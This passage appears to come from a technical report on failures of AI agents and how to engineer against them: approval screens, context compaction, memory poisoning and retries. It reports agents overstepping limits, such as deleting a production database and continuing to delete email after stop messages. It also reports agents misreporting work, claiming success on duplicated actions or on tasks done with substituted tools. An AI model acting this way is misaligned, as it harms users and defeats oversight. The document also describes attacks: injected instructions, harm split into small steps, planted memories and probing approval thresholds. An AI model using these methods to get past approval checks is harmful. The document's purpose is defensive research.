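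A similar failure happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in April 2026. Leib (2026) relates founder Jeremy Crane's account in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a mismatch in login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

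*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway engineer Abdelwahab, gives the company's own account. The agent had found a long-lived token on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens for a single project or workspace, but this one covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the company's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the agent used an older API that carried them out immediately.

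Railway restored the data from its own off-site backups and extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, while Crane blamed the lack of any confirmation. A narrower token could have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to reverse.

Abdelwahab also claims that agents can't go rogue if they use Railway's newer MCP server, because it offers only predefined tools. This is an overstatement, since an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, makes the broader point that agents can respect permission boundaries and still exceed the scope of their task. An approval step gives a person a chance to notice when this happens.

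### What the approval screen shows

The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Some products show more, such as a preview of the changed lines in a file or an outline of a whole plan, but rarely for individual commands.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A user who approves a short command to run a set-up script, for example, also approves whatever code the script contains.

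If the invoice assistant's approval prompt showed only "Pay €6,000 to account ending 4417?", the clerk would have little to judge the payment by. The clerk could decide much better if the prompt also showed that the account number came from Tuesday's email and differed from the one on file.

### Approval by habit

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, then reported 97% in August 2026. Neither figure is proof of carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9%. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, but they may have wanted a different plan rather than seen a danger.

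An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode missed 11% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and missed six that testers had refused.

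Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may well explain the drop, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so real users may be more careful. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

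Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

Many users turn the interruptions off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* warns that an "always allow" choice silently widens what the agent may do. A user who clicks it for one harmless command may also allow later commands that nobody will review.

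*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between repeated approvals and opaque automated review. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. A product that asks less often because a user keeps clicking "yes" may therefore be treating approvals given out of fatigue as real consent.

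### Harm divided into harmless steps

Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful sequence if each request looks innocent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and is allowed to send the company's auditor only the summary totals. Injected text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and nothing on the reviewer's screen shows where the file's contents came from.

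Their remedy is a monitor that records the ancestry of every file. If the agent writes a file *z′* from inputs z₁ to zₖ, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ),

where *L* is the set of sources from which a file may derive. The rule is deliberately cautious, because the new file inherits the ancestry of every input even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. The monitor classifies each proposed action as allowed, a violation or unknown. In the configuration that the researchers tested, it blocked both violations and unknowns, so it failed closed.

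They also tested how well people could judge such requests. They assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four approval screens, 20 to each. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
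| The call, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of reorganising that information is uncertain. After adjustment, the estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either of the last two screens. The analysis was exploratory. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests and took twice as long as with the simplest one.

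With the simplest screen, these volunteers still refused 45% of harmful requests, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. They had no other work to do and made only 12 decisions, half of which involved harm, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt in the middle of a coding job. The studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but the rarity of dangerous prompts and the distraction of other work probably explain part of the gap.

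### When the click isn't the user's

An approval also offers little protection if the software can't tell who gave it. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw that Manifold Security had found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser. The agent didn't check whether a click came from the user or another program. A rogue browser extension with access to Anthropic's website could therefore start any of nine preset tasks, three of which read the user's mail, latest document or calendar.

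In the default mode, the user still had to approve the action before the agent read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode, the task ran without approval. The attacker needed a malicious extension already in the user's browser. They couldn't write new instructions for the agent, because in May Anthropic had limited such outside requests to the preset tasks.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day but closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report that "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News found the flaw still present in the version released on 7 July, and Anthropic had not responded publicly by 14 July. Manifold also objected that the software could start a session with approvals switched off. Anthropic replied that this happened only for tasks users had already told the agent to run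 unattended.

The flaw was in the extension's ordinary code, and Manifold reproduced it with three different Claude models. A model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have fixed it. A guardrail that compares each action with the user's request would also have limited use, because an attacker could forge the request.

### Microsoft's twelve months of attacks

Microsoft's *red team*, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a classification of agent failures in April 2025. It revised the classification in June 2026, after twelve months of tests on agents already in use. In *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the team reports that bypassing human approval was the "most consistently exploited failure mode".

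The testers wore reviewers down with requests, split harmful outcomes into small steps and exploited systems that didn't always ask for approval when they should. The last method is a danger wherever the model decides whether to ask. Code enforces the €5,000 limit, but an instruction to "ask the clerk if anything looks unusual" would work only if the model judged something unusual, and a forger could use an email to try to convince it that nothing was. In several tests, the attack caused harm, such as data theft, without any human action after someone started the agent.

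Microsoft doesn't report success rates or how many systems it tested, so its ranking can't show how often approvals fail in general. The ranking is still valuable evidence because it comes from people who attacked real products, and it is consistent with the experiments on fatigue and divided harm.

The revision adds seven categories, each of which could affect the invoice assistant or an agent like it.

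| New category | Example |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply-chain compromise | A vendor's tool arrives with harmful instructions in its description |
| Goal hijacking | An email changes the purpose of the work while appearing to help with it |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | Another agent claims the clerk's authority, and the assistant accepts the claim |
| Computer-use visual attack | An invoice on the screen contains instructions too small for a person to notice |
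| Session context contamination | An early email biases a later payment without setting off any check |
| MCP and plugin abuse | One outside server changes how the assistant uses another server's tool |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The assistant reveals which payments need approval |

The last category makes approval steps easier to defeat. A forger who learns of the €5,000 limit can ask for €4,900. Microsoft found that many of its highest-impact attacks depended on such details, which testers could often get just by asking the agent.

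### Fewer questions about actions that matter more

If people pay less attention with every approval prompt, designers should save approvals for actions that can do serious harm and can't be undone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes that engineers sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether someone could reverse them. Fixed rules first block the most dangerous actions and then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. Microsoft also recommends stricter approvals for irreversible actions, with fixed conditions for when to ask. It advises building the approval prompt from the actual tool calls, because an agent's description can make a harmful action sound routine.

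The invoice assistant would then need no approval to read emails or look up orders. It could pay accounts the company has used before, up to a weekly limit. The first payment to a new or changed account would always need approval, however small. The clerk would see the old account number, the new one and the email it came from, and would call the supplier on a phone number already on file. If three of the week's 200 invoices had new bank details, the clerk would make three such decisions. Under the original rule, the clerk reviews large payments to familiar suppliers but never sees the forger's request for €3,200.

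The approval should also arrive through a channel that the agent can't operate. Crane suggests a text message or email for destructive actions.

Deciding which actions are reversible can be difficult. At Railway, a customer could undo a deletion made through the dashboard, but not the same deletion made through the older interface. An undo period helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and nobody can recall a confidential file once an outsider has read it. Reversible steps can also lead to an irreversible one, as when the assistant edits the supplier table and then pays the new account.

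None of these studies directly tested whether people examine rare, specific prompts more carefully than frequent ones. The decline over a session in Anthropic's experiment suggests they would. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, even though its classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

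## Context limits, summaries and memory

A company can write code that holds every payment to a new account until a person approves it. A user with no access to the code might instead type "Never pay a new account without asking me" at the start of a session. The invoice assistant would probably follow this instruction while it is in context, but during a long job the instruction may drop out of the context.

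### What happens when the context fills up

Most agent software frees space once the context fills 90% to 95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). It can delete the oldest text (truncation) or replace old tool results with short placeholders. Most popular coding agents rely mainly on compaction, in which the software asks a model to summarise the work so far, then starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

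Suppose the assistant has handled 120 of the week's 200 invoices when its context fills up. The summary might state that the task is to pay invoices that match an order, that 120 are finished, and that two suppliers still owe a corrected invoice. This is accurate and enough to finish the job, but it leaves out the rule about new accounts. When invoice 121 lists a new account for a €3,200 payment, the model has no instruction in its context to stop and ask.

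If the orchestration layer compared each account with the supplier table, compaction couldn't remove the rule, because the code for that check isn't part of the context. A rule in the system prompt is also fairly safe if the software keeps that prompt unchanged during compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) put the same rules in different places and then compacted the context. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in the preserved system prompt, but they rose by 50 percentage points when it was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool.

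A lost constraint is one of four faults that can arise when software shortens, stores or reuses context.

| Fault | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Lost constraint | The summary leaves out the rule about new accounts |
| Stale fact | A note from March still gives a bank account that the supplier has closed |
| Leakage between tasks | Payment terms agreed with one supplier affect another supplier's invoice |
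| Lost source | A supplier's email asking for payment to a new account becomes the note "User wants this supplier paid to the new account" |

These faults need different remedies. For example, keeping more of the old text protects constraints, but it also keeps more stale facts and material from other tasks.

### The deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described how the open-source agent OpenClaw had started deleting her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue said the agent lost her instruction in the process. It then deleted hundreds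 of emails.

Willison (2026) describes Yue's screenshots, which include the messages "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, so Yue had to run to the host computer and end the agent's processes there.

The explanation is based on Yue's own account, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the events as reported rather than established. Yue wasn't sure of the whole cause. She had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one.

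Compaction could explain why the deletions began, but it can't be the whole reason they continued, because Yue sent her stop messages afterwards. Either the software didn't deliver them to the model in time or the model kept deleting despite them. Better summaries would fix neither problem, so an agent that can delete mail needs a stop control that works outside the conversation.

Afterwards, the agent replied that it had saved the approval requirement to memory as a hard rule. That rule is still only text, and in Chen's test, memory entries were almost as vulnerable to compaction as users' instructions.

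### How often a rule survives a summary

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using a simulated inbox and the open model gpt-oss-120b. They told the agent to suggest deletions but not to act without permission. After compaction, they sent a scripted message that told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted mail afterwards in 30 of them.

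The rule survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted mail in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was gone (37%). The difference is large, although the sessions came from only 20 random starting points, each with five wordings of the message to continue, so they aren't 100 independent trials.

When the researchers repeated the rule in that message, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam, an error that repeating the rule doesn't correct.

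Chen's main experiment tested nine rules on seven models. No model broke a rule when the rule was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Chen had set a tight word limit for the summaries, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use. When he lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

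To check that the missing rule, rather than the session's length, caused the violations, Chen edited the summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when he removed it from the summary and in none when he put it back. He also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in one of 15 runs when working from its own summaries, but in eight when working from DeepSeek-V4's. A company that uses a cheaper model to write summaries should therefore test that model too, even if the agent's main model is reliable.

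Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company rules, such as a ban on purchases above $100, but by only six points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as exposing a customer's identity number. A model's training wouldn't teach it a company's own rules, such as a requirement that the accounts department approve new accounts.

### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

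Estimates of how many rules survive compaction vary widely. Wang and colleagues attached a rule to the first message of conversations about 100,000 tokens long, and on average 17% of the rules survived. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints from 44 real sessions with Claude Code and found that 81% were still in the next summary.

The settings explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues used mostly small or open models. They built many of the conversations by joining shorter ones on similar topics, and they added the same 15 prepared rules to every conversation, whatever its topic. But even when the rules were 126 constraints from actual software requests, no method kept more than 28.6% of them with those models. GPT-5.4-mini, the one commercial model they tested, kept as many as 98% of the rules in one setting and as few as 6.7% in another.

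The 81% figure, however, includes many constraints that a summary could hardly omit. More than a third described features the user wanted, and only 6.2% of those disappeared. The summaries lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The rule about new accounts is this kind of instruction, so a loss rate of about one in three is probably a better guide for the invoice assistant than either headline figure. That estimate comes from a fairly small sample of coding work.

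It also covers only one compaction, and a long job may need many. If each summary independently kept a rule with probability *s*, the rule would survive *k* summaries with probability *sᵏ*.

Salle and colleagues measured how well rules survive repeated summaries, using agents that had to rebuild a program from scratch. Three rules in the first message told the agent not to copy the original, not to use the internet and not to base its code on the original. The first summary lost an average of 0.92 rules out of three, so *s*, the share of rules a summary keeps, was about 0.69. If every summary kept that share, about 2% of the rules would survive ten summaries, but about 36% did.

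The formula fails partly because the models differed. Of the three rules, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries were missing about half a rule on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex's were missing 2.73. Rules tend to last with some models and disappear almost immediately with others. Once a rule is gone, later summaries can't restore it, because the model writes them from earlier summaries. By the thirtieth summary, an average of 2.65 rules were missing, even though the summary instructions told the model to keep constraints.

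The agents' scores were little help in detecting lost rules. Salle and colleagues found that the compaction threshold made no measurable difference to the task performance of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An agent that forgets what it has built can reread its files, but it can't recover a rule that way if the rule appeared only in the conversation. The researchers saw agents cheat, but the cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't have started it.

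### The Claude Code fault of spring 2026

A programming error can also make software discard the wrong text. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints to three changes, one of which affected the context. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can use its reasons for previous edits when it chooses the next one. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make sessions cheaper to resume by clearing old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

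A bug made the software clear the reasoning on every later turn as well. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current work disappeared. The agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the staff's command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

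Two other changes contributed to the complaints besides the context fault. From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used a lower default level of reasoning effort, and for four days in April its system prompt limited the length of answers, which made its coding worse. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed. Still, the episode shows that a context fault can make a model seem less capable to users even when the model itself hasn't changed.

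Discarding reasoning affects some models more than others. When Salle and colleagues removed earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's didn't fall. A setting that works well with one model may therefore hurt performance after a switch to another.

### Stale facts, leaks and lost sources

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests of agents whose memory systems only add entries. After earlier facts had reversed, these agents performed worse than agents with no memory. An outdated note about a supplier's bank, for example, may lead the invoice assistant to skip looking up the account, which it would have to do if it had no note.

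Leakage between tasks can expose private data as well as cause mistakes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that recalls one user's health data in another user's session. The usual precaution is to keep a separate store for each user and task. But deleting text from a conversation may not remove its influence completely, because servers that run models often save intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text twice. In another test cited by Shah and Kathrotia, calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the saved calculations fixed every case. The researchers expect this fault mainly on servers that keep a session's calculations after an attempt is abandoned.

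The loss of sources is harder to notice because the stored claim can be an accurate record of what someone wrote. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests software that turns conversations into lasting memory entries. An entry fails if it drops the low-authority source of a claim and presents the claim as the user's own fact, preference, decision or standing rule. For example, if "The supplier asked for payment to a new account" is stored as "Pay this supplier at the new account", the entry no longer shows that the request came from the supplier, and a later model could reasonably treat it as an order.

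Shah and Kathrotia report that this fault appeared in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model in that test. The count doesn't show how often the fault happens in any one system, but the invoice assistant's developers shouldn't assume their memory software is the exception.

### How a planted memory works

An attacker can use the loss of sources to make a prompt injection last. In an earlier example, the assistant misread an email in March, saved a false note that a supplier had changed banks and paid the wrong account in May. An attacker could produce the same note by forging an email. No payment is due when the forged email arrives in March, so a payment check has nothing to examine. When the supplier's genuine invoice arrives in May, the false note enters the context in the assistant's own wording, alongside correct notes.

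By May the forger's email is no longer in the context, so a filter that scans incoming text can't detect it. An investigator who opened the May session would find a real invoice, a matching order and a plausible note. To trace the note to the email, the company would need the record of the March session, which it may have deleted. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping such records as long as any memory that came from them is kept.

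A note that stays in memory also gives the attacker repeated chances to cause harm without having to send anything more. If 50 later sessions recalled the note and each had an independent 10% chance of acting on it, the chance of at least one harmful action would be about 99.5%. The chance may be lower if the sessions aren't independent, since a model that ignores the note once may ignore it every time.

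The research that Shah and Kathrotia summarise shows two ways to plant an entry. In an attack published in 2024, the attacker could write to a memory or document store that the agent used. The planted entries took effect only when a user's request contained a certain phrase. Ordinary tests would have been unlikely to reveal them, because the agent's normal accuracy didn't drop.

In a 2026 attack, a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the page's instructions to memory and later recalled them on other websites, which bypassed permission checks. The attacker needed no access to the memory store. A check on the site the agent is visiting can't find an instruction that came from a different site days earlier.

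Both were research attacks, so neither shows how often criminals succeed. Microsoft's revised list of agent failures includes a related problem, session context contamination.

Besides adding false entries, attackers can try to get a rule left out of the summary. The model that writes the summary reads the same emails and web pages as the agent, so text in them can influence what it omits. Chen tested a fixed text of this kind. The average violation rate was 28%, against 30% after ordinary compaction, but for GLM-5.1 it rose from zero to 22%. After he optimised the text, it worked on every model. One model on which the fixed text had never worked now broke the rule in 65% of runs.

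### Pinned rules

One remedy, *pinning*, keeps rules out of the summary. The orchestration layer stores each rule separately and puts it back into the context after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, pinning used about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30% to zero. Violations also stayed at zero under the fixed attack.

Chen's experiment started with known rules, but real users mix rules with other requests. Wang and colleagues therefore had a small model read each user message and copy any rules it found into a list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the kind of conversation. With the list added to the summary, a model chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of test questions. Without it, the figure was about 54%, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers.

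The small model read only the user's messages, which keeps text in a supplier's email off the list unless the user pastes it in. But this also leaves out rules from other sources, such as a policy document that the agent opens. Users withdraw and change rules, so a list that only grows will eventually contain outdated ones. Pinning a rule also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, as shown by the 13 sessions in which it made deletions after the rule was repeated.

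Simpler measures help less. An instruction to preserve constraints improved the summaries in Wang and colleagues' tests, but the summaries still lost more than 60% of the rules in ordinary chat. A rule is more likely to survive if the user calls it important, repeats it or states it late in the conversation. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file that the agent could reopen, but this didn't improve task performance. It would probably do little to recover lost rules either, since an agent without the rule has no particular reason to search for it.

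Replacing old tool results with placeholders leaves the user's words unchanged. In a coding test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents using placeholders solved as many tasks as agents using summaries, and cost less to run. The method works only while tool results take up most of the context, because the user's messages and the model's own text keep growing.

### Labels, expiry dates and reviews

To prevent the loss of authorship, the software can store a source label with each entry, recording who made the claim and how much authority that person has. In the test of 49 combinations, these labels eliminated the unauthorised actions caused by the fault. However, an attacker can try to mislead a model that assigns the labels, or forge the source if the software looks for it in the text itself. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which a single planted line defeated a simple source check in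 most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to have the software record which tool call had produced each piece of text.

Labels are also awkward to combine. When a summary draws on 50 trusted messages and one stranger's email, the cautious choice is to mark the whole summary as untrusted, but then the user's own rules in it lose their authority. Summarising trusted and untrusted text separately avoids this, provided the software keeps the two apart from the start. Labels also can't show whether a claim is true. If a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox, the label "source: supplier" will still look correct on the criminal's messages.

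Expiry dates limit how long a stale or planted entry can do harm. A 30-day limit would have removed the March note before May, but not before a payment in the first week of April. It would also delete a standing rule that the user still wants, so expiry suits facts better than rules. Memory systems can instead revoke an entry when newer information contradicts it, which preserved accuracy in the tests with changing facts. An attacker could then displace a true entry by sending a false update, unless the system also checks who sent the update.

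The company can also require a review before the assistant saves anything. For coding agents, automated tests can show that a saved procedure works, although Shah and Kathrotia warn that code can pass such tests and still be insecure. Web and office tasks rarely have such tests. A clerk reviewing every entry might face dozens a day, enough to cause approval fatigue. It would be better for the clerk to review only entries about accounts, payment terms or permissions, with the original email beside each one. Even then, a note that looks harmless could affect a later payment.

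For bank details, the company can avoid most of these problems by never storing them in the assistant's memory. The assistant would look up the account in the supplier table before each payment, and code would hold any payment to a different account. Many developers haven't backed their most important rules with code in this way. In a study of instruction files for coding agents that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software, so they depended on the model reading and following them.

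## Retries, fallbacks and hand-offs between agents

The invoice assistant relies on outside services, all of which fail now and then. The bank's server may not respond, the order lookup may be down, the fraud check may time out, or the model's provider may have an outage. The orchestration layer or the model then has to retry, use a substitute, continue without the missing step, or stop. A wrong choice can cause harm even without an attacker, and an attacker can sometimes cause the service failure.

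### Paying the same invoice twice

Suppose the assistant orders a payment of €3,200 and the bank doesn't reply. The order may never have arrived, the bank may have paid but its confirmation got lost, or the order may still be in a queue and go through a minute later. The assistant gets the same timeout in each case. Retrying is right if the order never arrived, but in the other two cases it pays the supplier twice.

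Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, write the condition for a justified retry *a* as

Admit(a) = Protected(a) or, for every w in W, [Terminal(w) and EffectFree(w)].

An *idempotency key* is a unique label for a request. A retry is protected if it carries the same key as the first attempt and the service promises to act only once on each key. Without a key, a retry is safe only if the evidence establishes that the first attempt has ended for good and changed nothing. A timeout can't establish that, so retrying after one without a key is risky even if it happens to cause no harm.

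*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents fail to carry out an action exactly once when a service develops a fault. Nine recent models worked on tasks such as billing customers and announcing a software release, using six simulated services in which Li could cause specific faults. Ordinary software then counted the actions that had taken effect.

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate action, six strongest models |
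|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The action took effect, but the service reported an error | 8% |
| The request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The strongest models usually look up whether an action took effect before they repeat it, which prevents duplicates if the action succeeded and only the reply was lost. Two weaker models checked less reliably and duplicated the action in 18% of those runs. If the request is still in progress, the lookup finds nothing, so the agent repeats the request and both go through. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate on this fault, 25%, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. All 123 runs in which the agent waited at least a minute before repeating the request produced a duplicate. When the network delivers a request twice, no error appears,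 so the agent has no reason to check.

Li caused the fault in these runs, so the rates don't measure how often real payments are duplicated. The instructions also told the agents to do everything exactly once, and the weaker and faster models did markedly worse without that sentence.

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. The proof compares a world in which the request has vanished with one in which it will take effect after a delay δ. An agent that always finishes the task must repeat the request in the first world by some time T. The second world looks the same until the delayed request shows up in the records, so the agent repeats the request there too. If the records lag by λ, any delay longer than T + λ leads to a duplicate.

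Knowing the maximum delay would help, because the agent could wait that long and then check. When delays were fixed at 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even software that waited an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

Idempotency keys work much better. When Li made every service accept a key, the agents attached one in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delay caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

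So the orchestration layer should attach the key rather than leave it to the model, because a payment shouldn't depend on how a prompt labels a key. In *RetryBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna had the correct key, but the prompt also displayed an invalid one. Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key a "candidate recovery key", but in 39 when the prompt called it an "alternative key string". Two related models, Sol and Terra, got all 40 right with either wording. The test covered only four simulated software tasks.

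The software must also build the key from the right information. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it as

k = hash(agent, action type, payload, time period),

where the hash function turns its inputs into a short code. If the assistant's model wrote a different reference line when it retried the payment, the payload would change and the key with it. A retry in the next time period would get a new key too. Conversely, two genuine invoices for the same sum could share a key, and the bank would ignore the second payment. A key based on the supplier and invoice number would avoid these problems, as long as the company pays each invoice in a single payment.

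If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, asking a person is safer than checking and retrying. In Li's tests, agents duplicated fewer actions on services that offered no way to check whether an action had gone through (13%) than on services that did (28% to 31%). When they couldn't check, the agents asked the simulated operator for help in 87% of the affected runs.

Many software libraries also retry failed requests automatically, without the model's involvement. When Li added such retries, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Agents rarely noticed duplicate actions, whatever their cause, and reported success in 90% of the runs that contained one.

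### Retrying what cannot succeed

Retrying can fix a temporary failure, such as a busy server, but not a rejected password. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which a simulated customer asked Grok 4.6 for the status of an order. The agent needlessly asked for a PIN, and the customer made one up. The agent tried that PIN 18 times, and the system rejected it each time. The agent had meanwhile found that the order had been delivered, but it kept asking for the PIN until the task reached its ten-minute limit. The invented PIN was partly a fault of the simulation, but a cap on identical failed calls would still have stopped the loop.

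The wording of an error also affects what the agent tries next. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), software blocked actions because the facts behind them had changed, which made any retry unsafe. Agents retried in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the data had a new version. The rate fell to 26.6% when up-to-date data was added, to 5.2% when the message also identified the block as a failed precondition, and to 1.6% when the message named the condition and the current value.

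For the invoice assistant, the message "Payment refused because the account differs from the one on file" would make the model much less likely to retry than "payment failed" would. The block still has to be enforced in code, since even the best message did not eliminate retries.

### Missing tools and actions that can't be undone

If the order lookup is down, the assistant might search old emails for the order instead. The emails may show what the supplier claims the company ordered, but the company needs to check the invoice against its own record. The assistant could then match the invoice to the supplier's claim and report that it had found the order.

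In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognise when they should stop. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair was safe to carry out. The other differed in a single detail, such as a missing tool or a contradictory record, that meant the agent should refuse or ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, handling both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have carried out, but held back on only 59% of the tasks that called for it.

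In one case, the researchers had removed the tool that the instructions required for reading a student's financial-aid application. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools and reported their findings as if they had read the application. In another case, the agent correctly said that the required word-count tool was missing but continued with the later steps. Gemini 3 Flash once called no tools and invented a stock of relief supplies and a submission number.

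The researchers picked these cases as examples, so they don't show how common substitution is. Missing tools were the easiest of the eight problem types, with both versions right in about two-thirds of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest, at 28%.

The models were no more cautious when an action would change something than when the user only wanted a report. GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro all tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account when asked, and failed only because the balance was too low. Gemini 3 Flash deleted an entire documents folder, including the archive it had just created there. In a travel task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

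The user had asked for the transfer and the deletion, so the agents were arguably following a legitimate order. A company also might not want an agent to question every large instruction. That is a reason to put the approval step in code, so that the transfer needs confirmation whether or not the model flags it as unusual.

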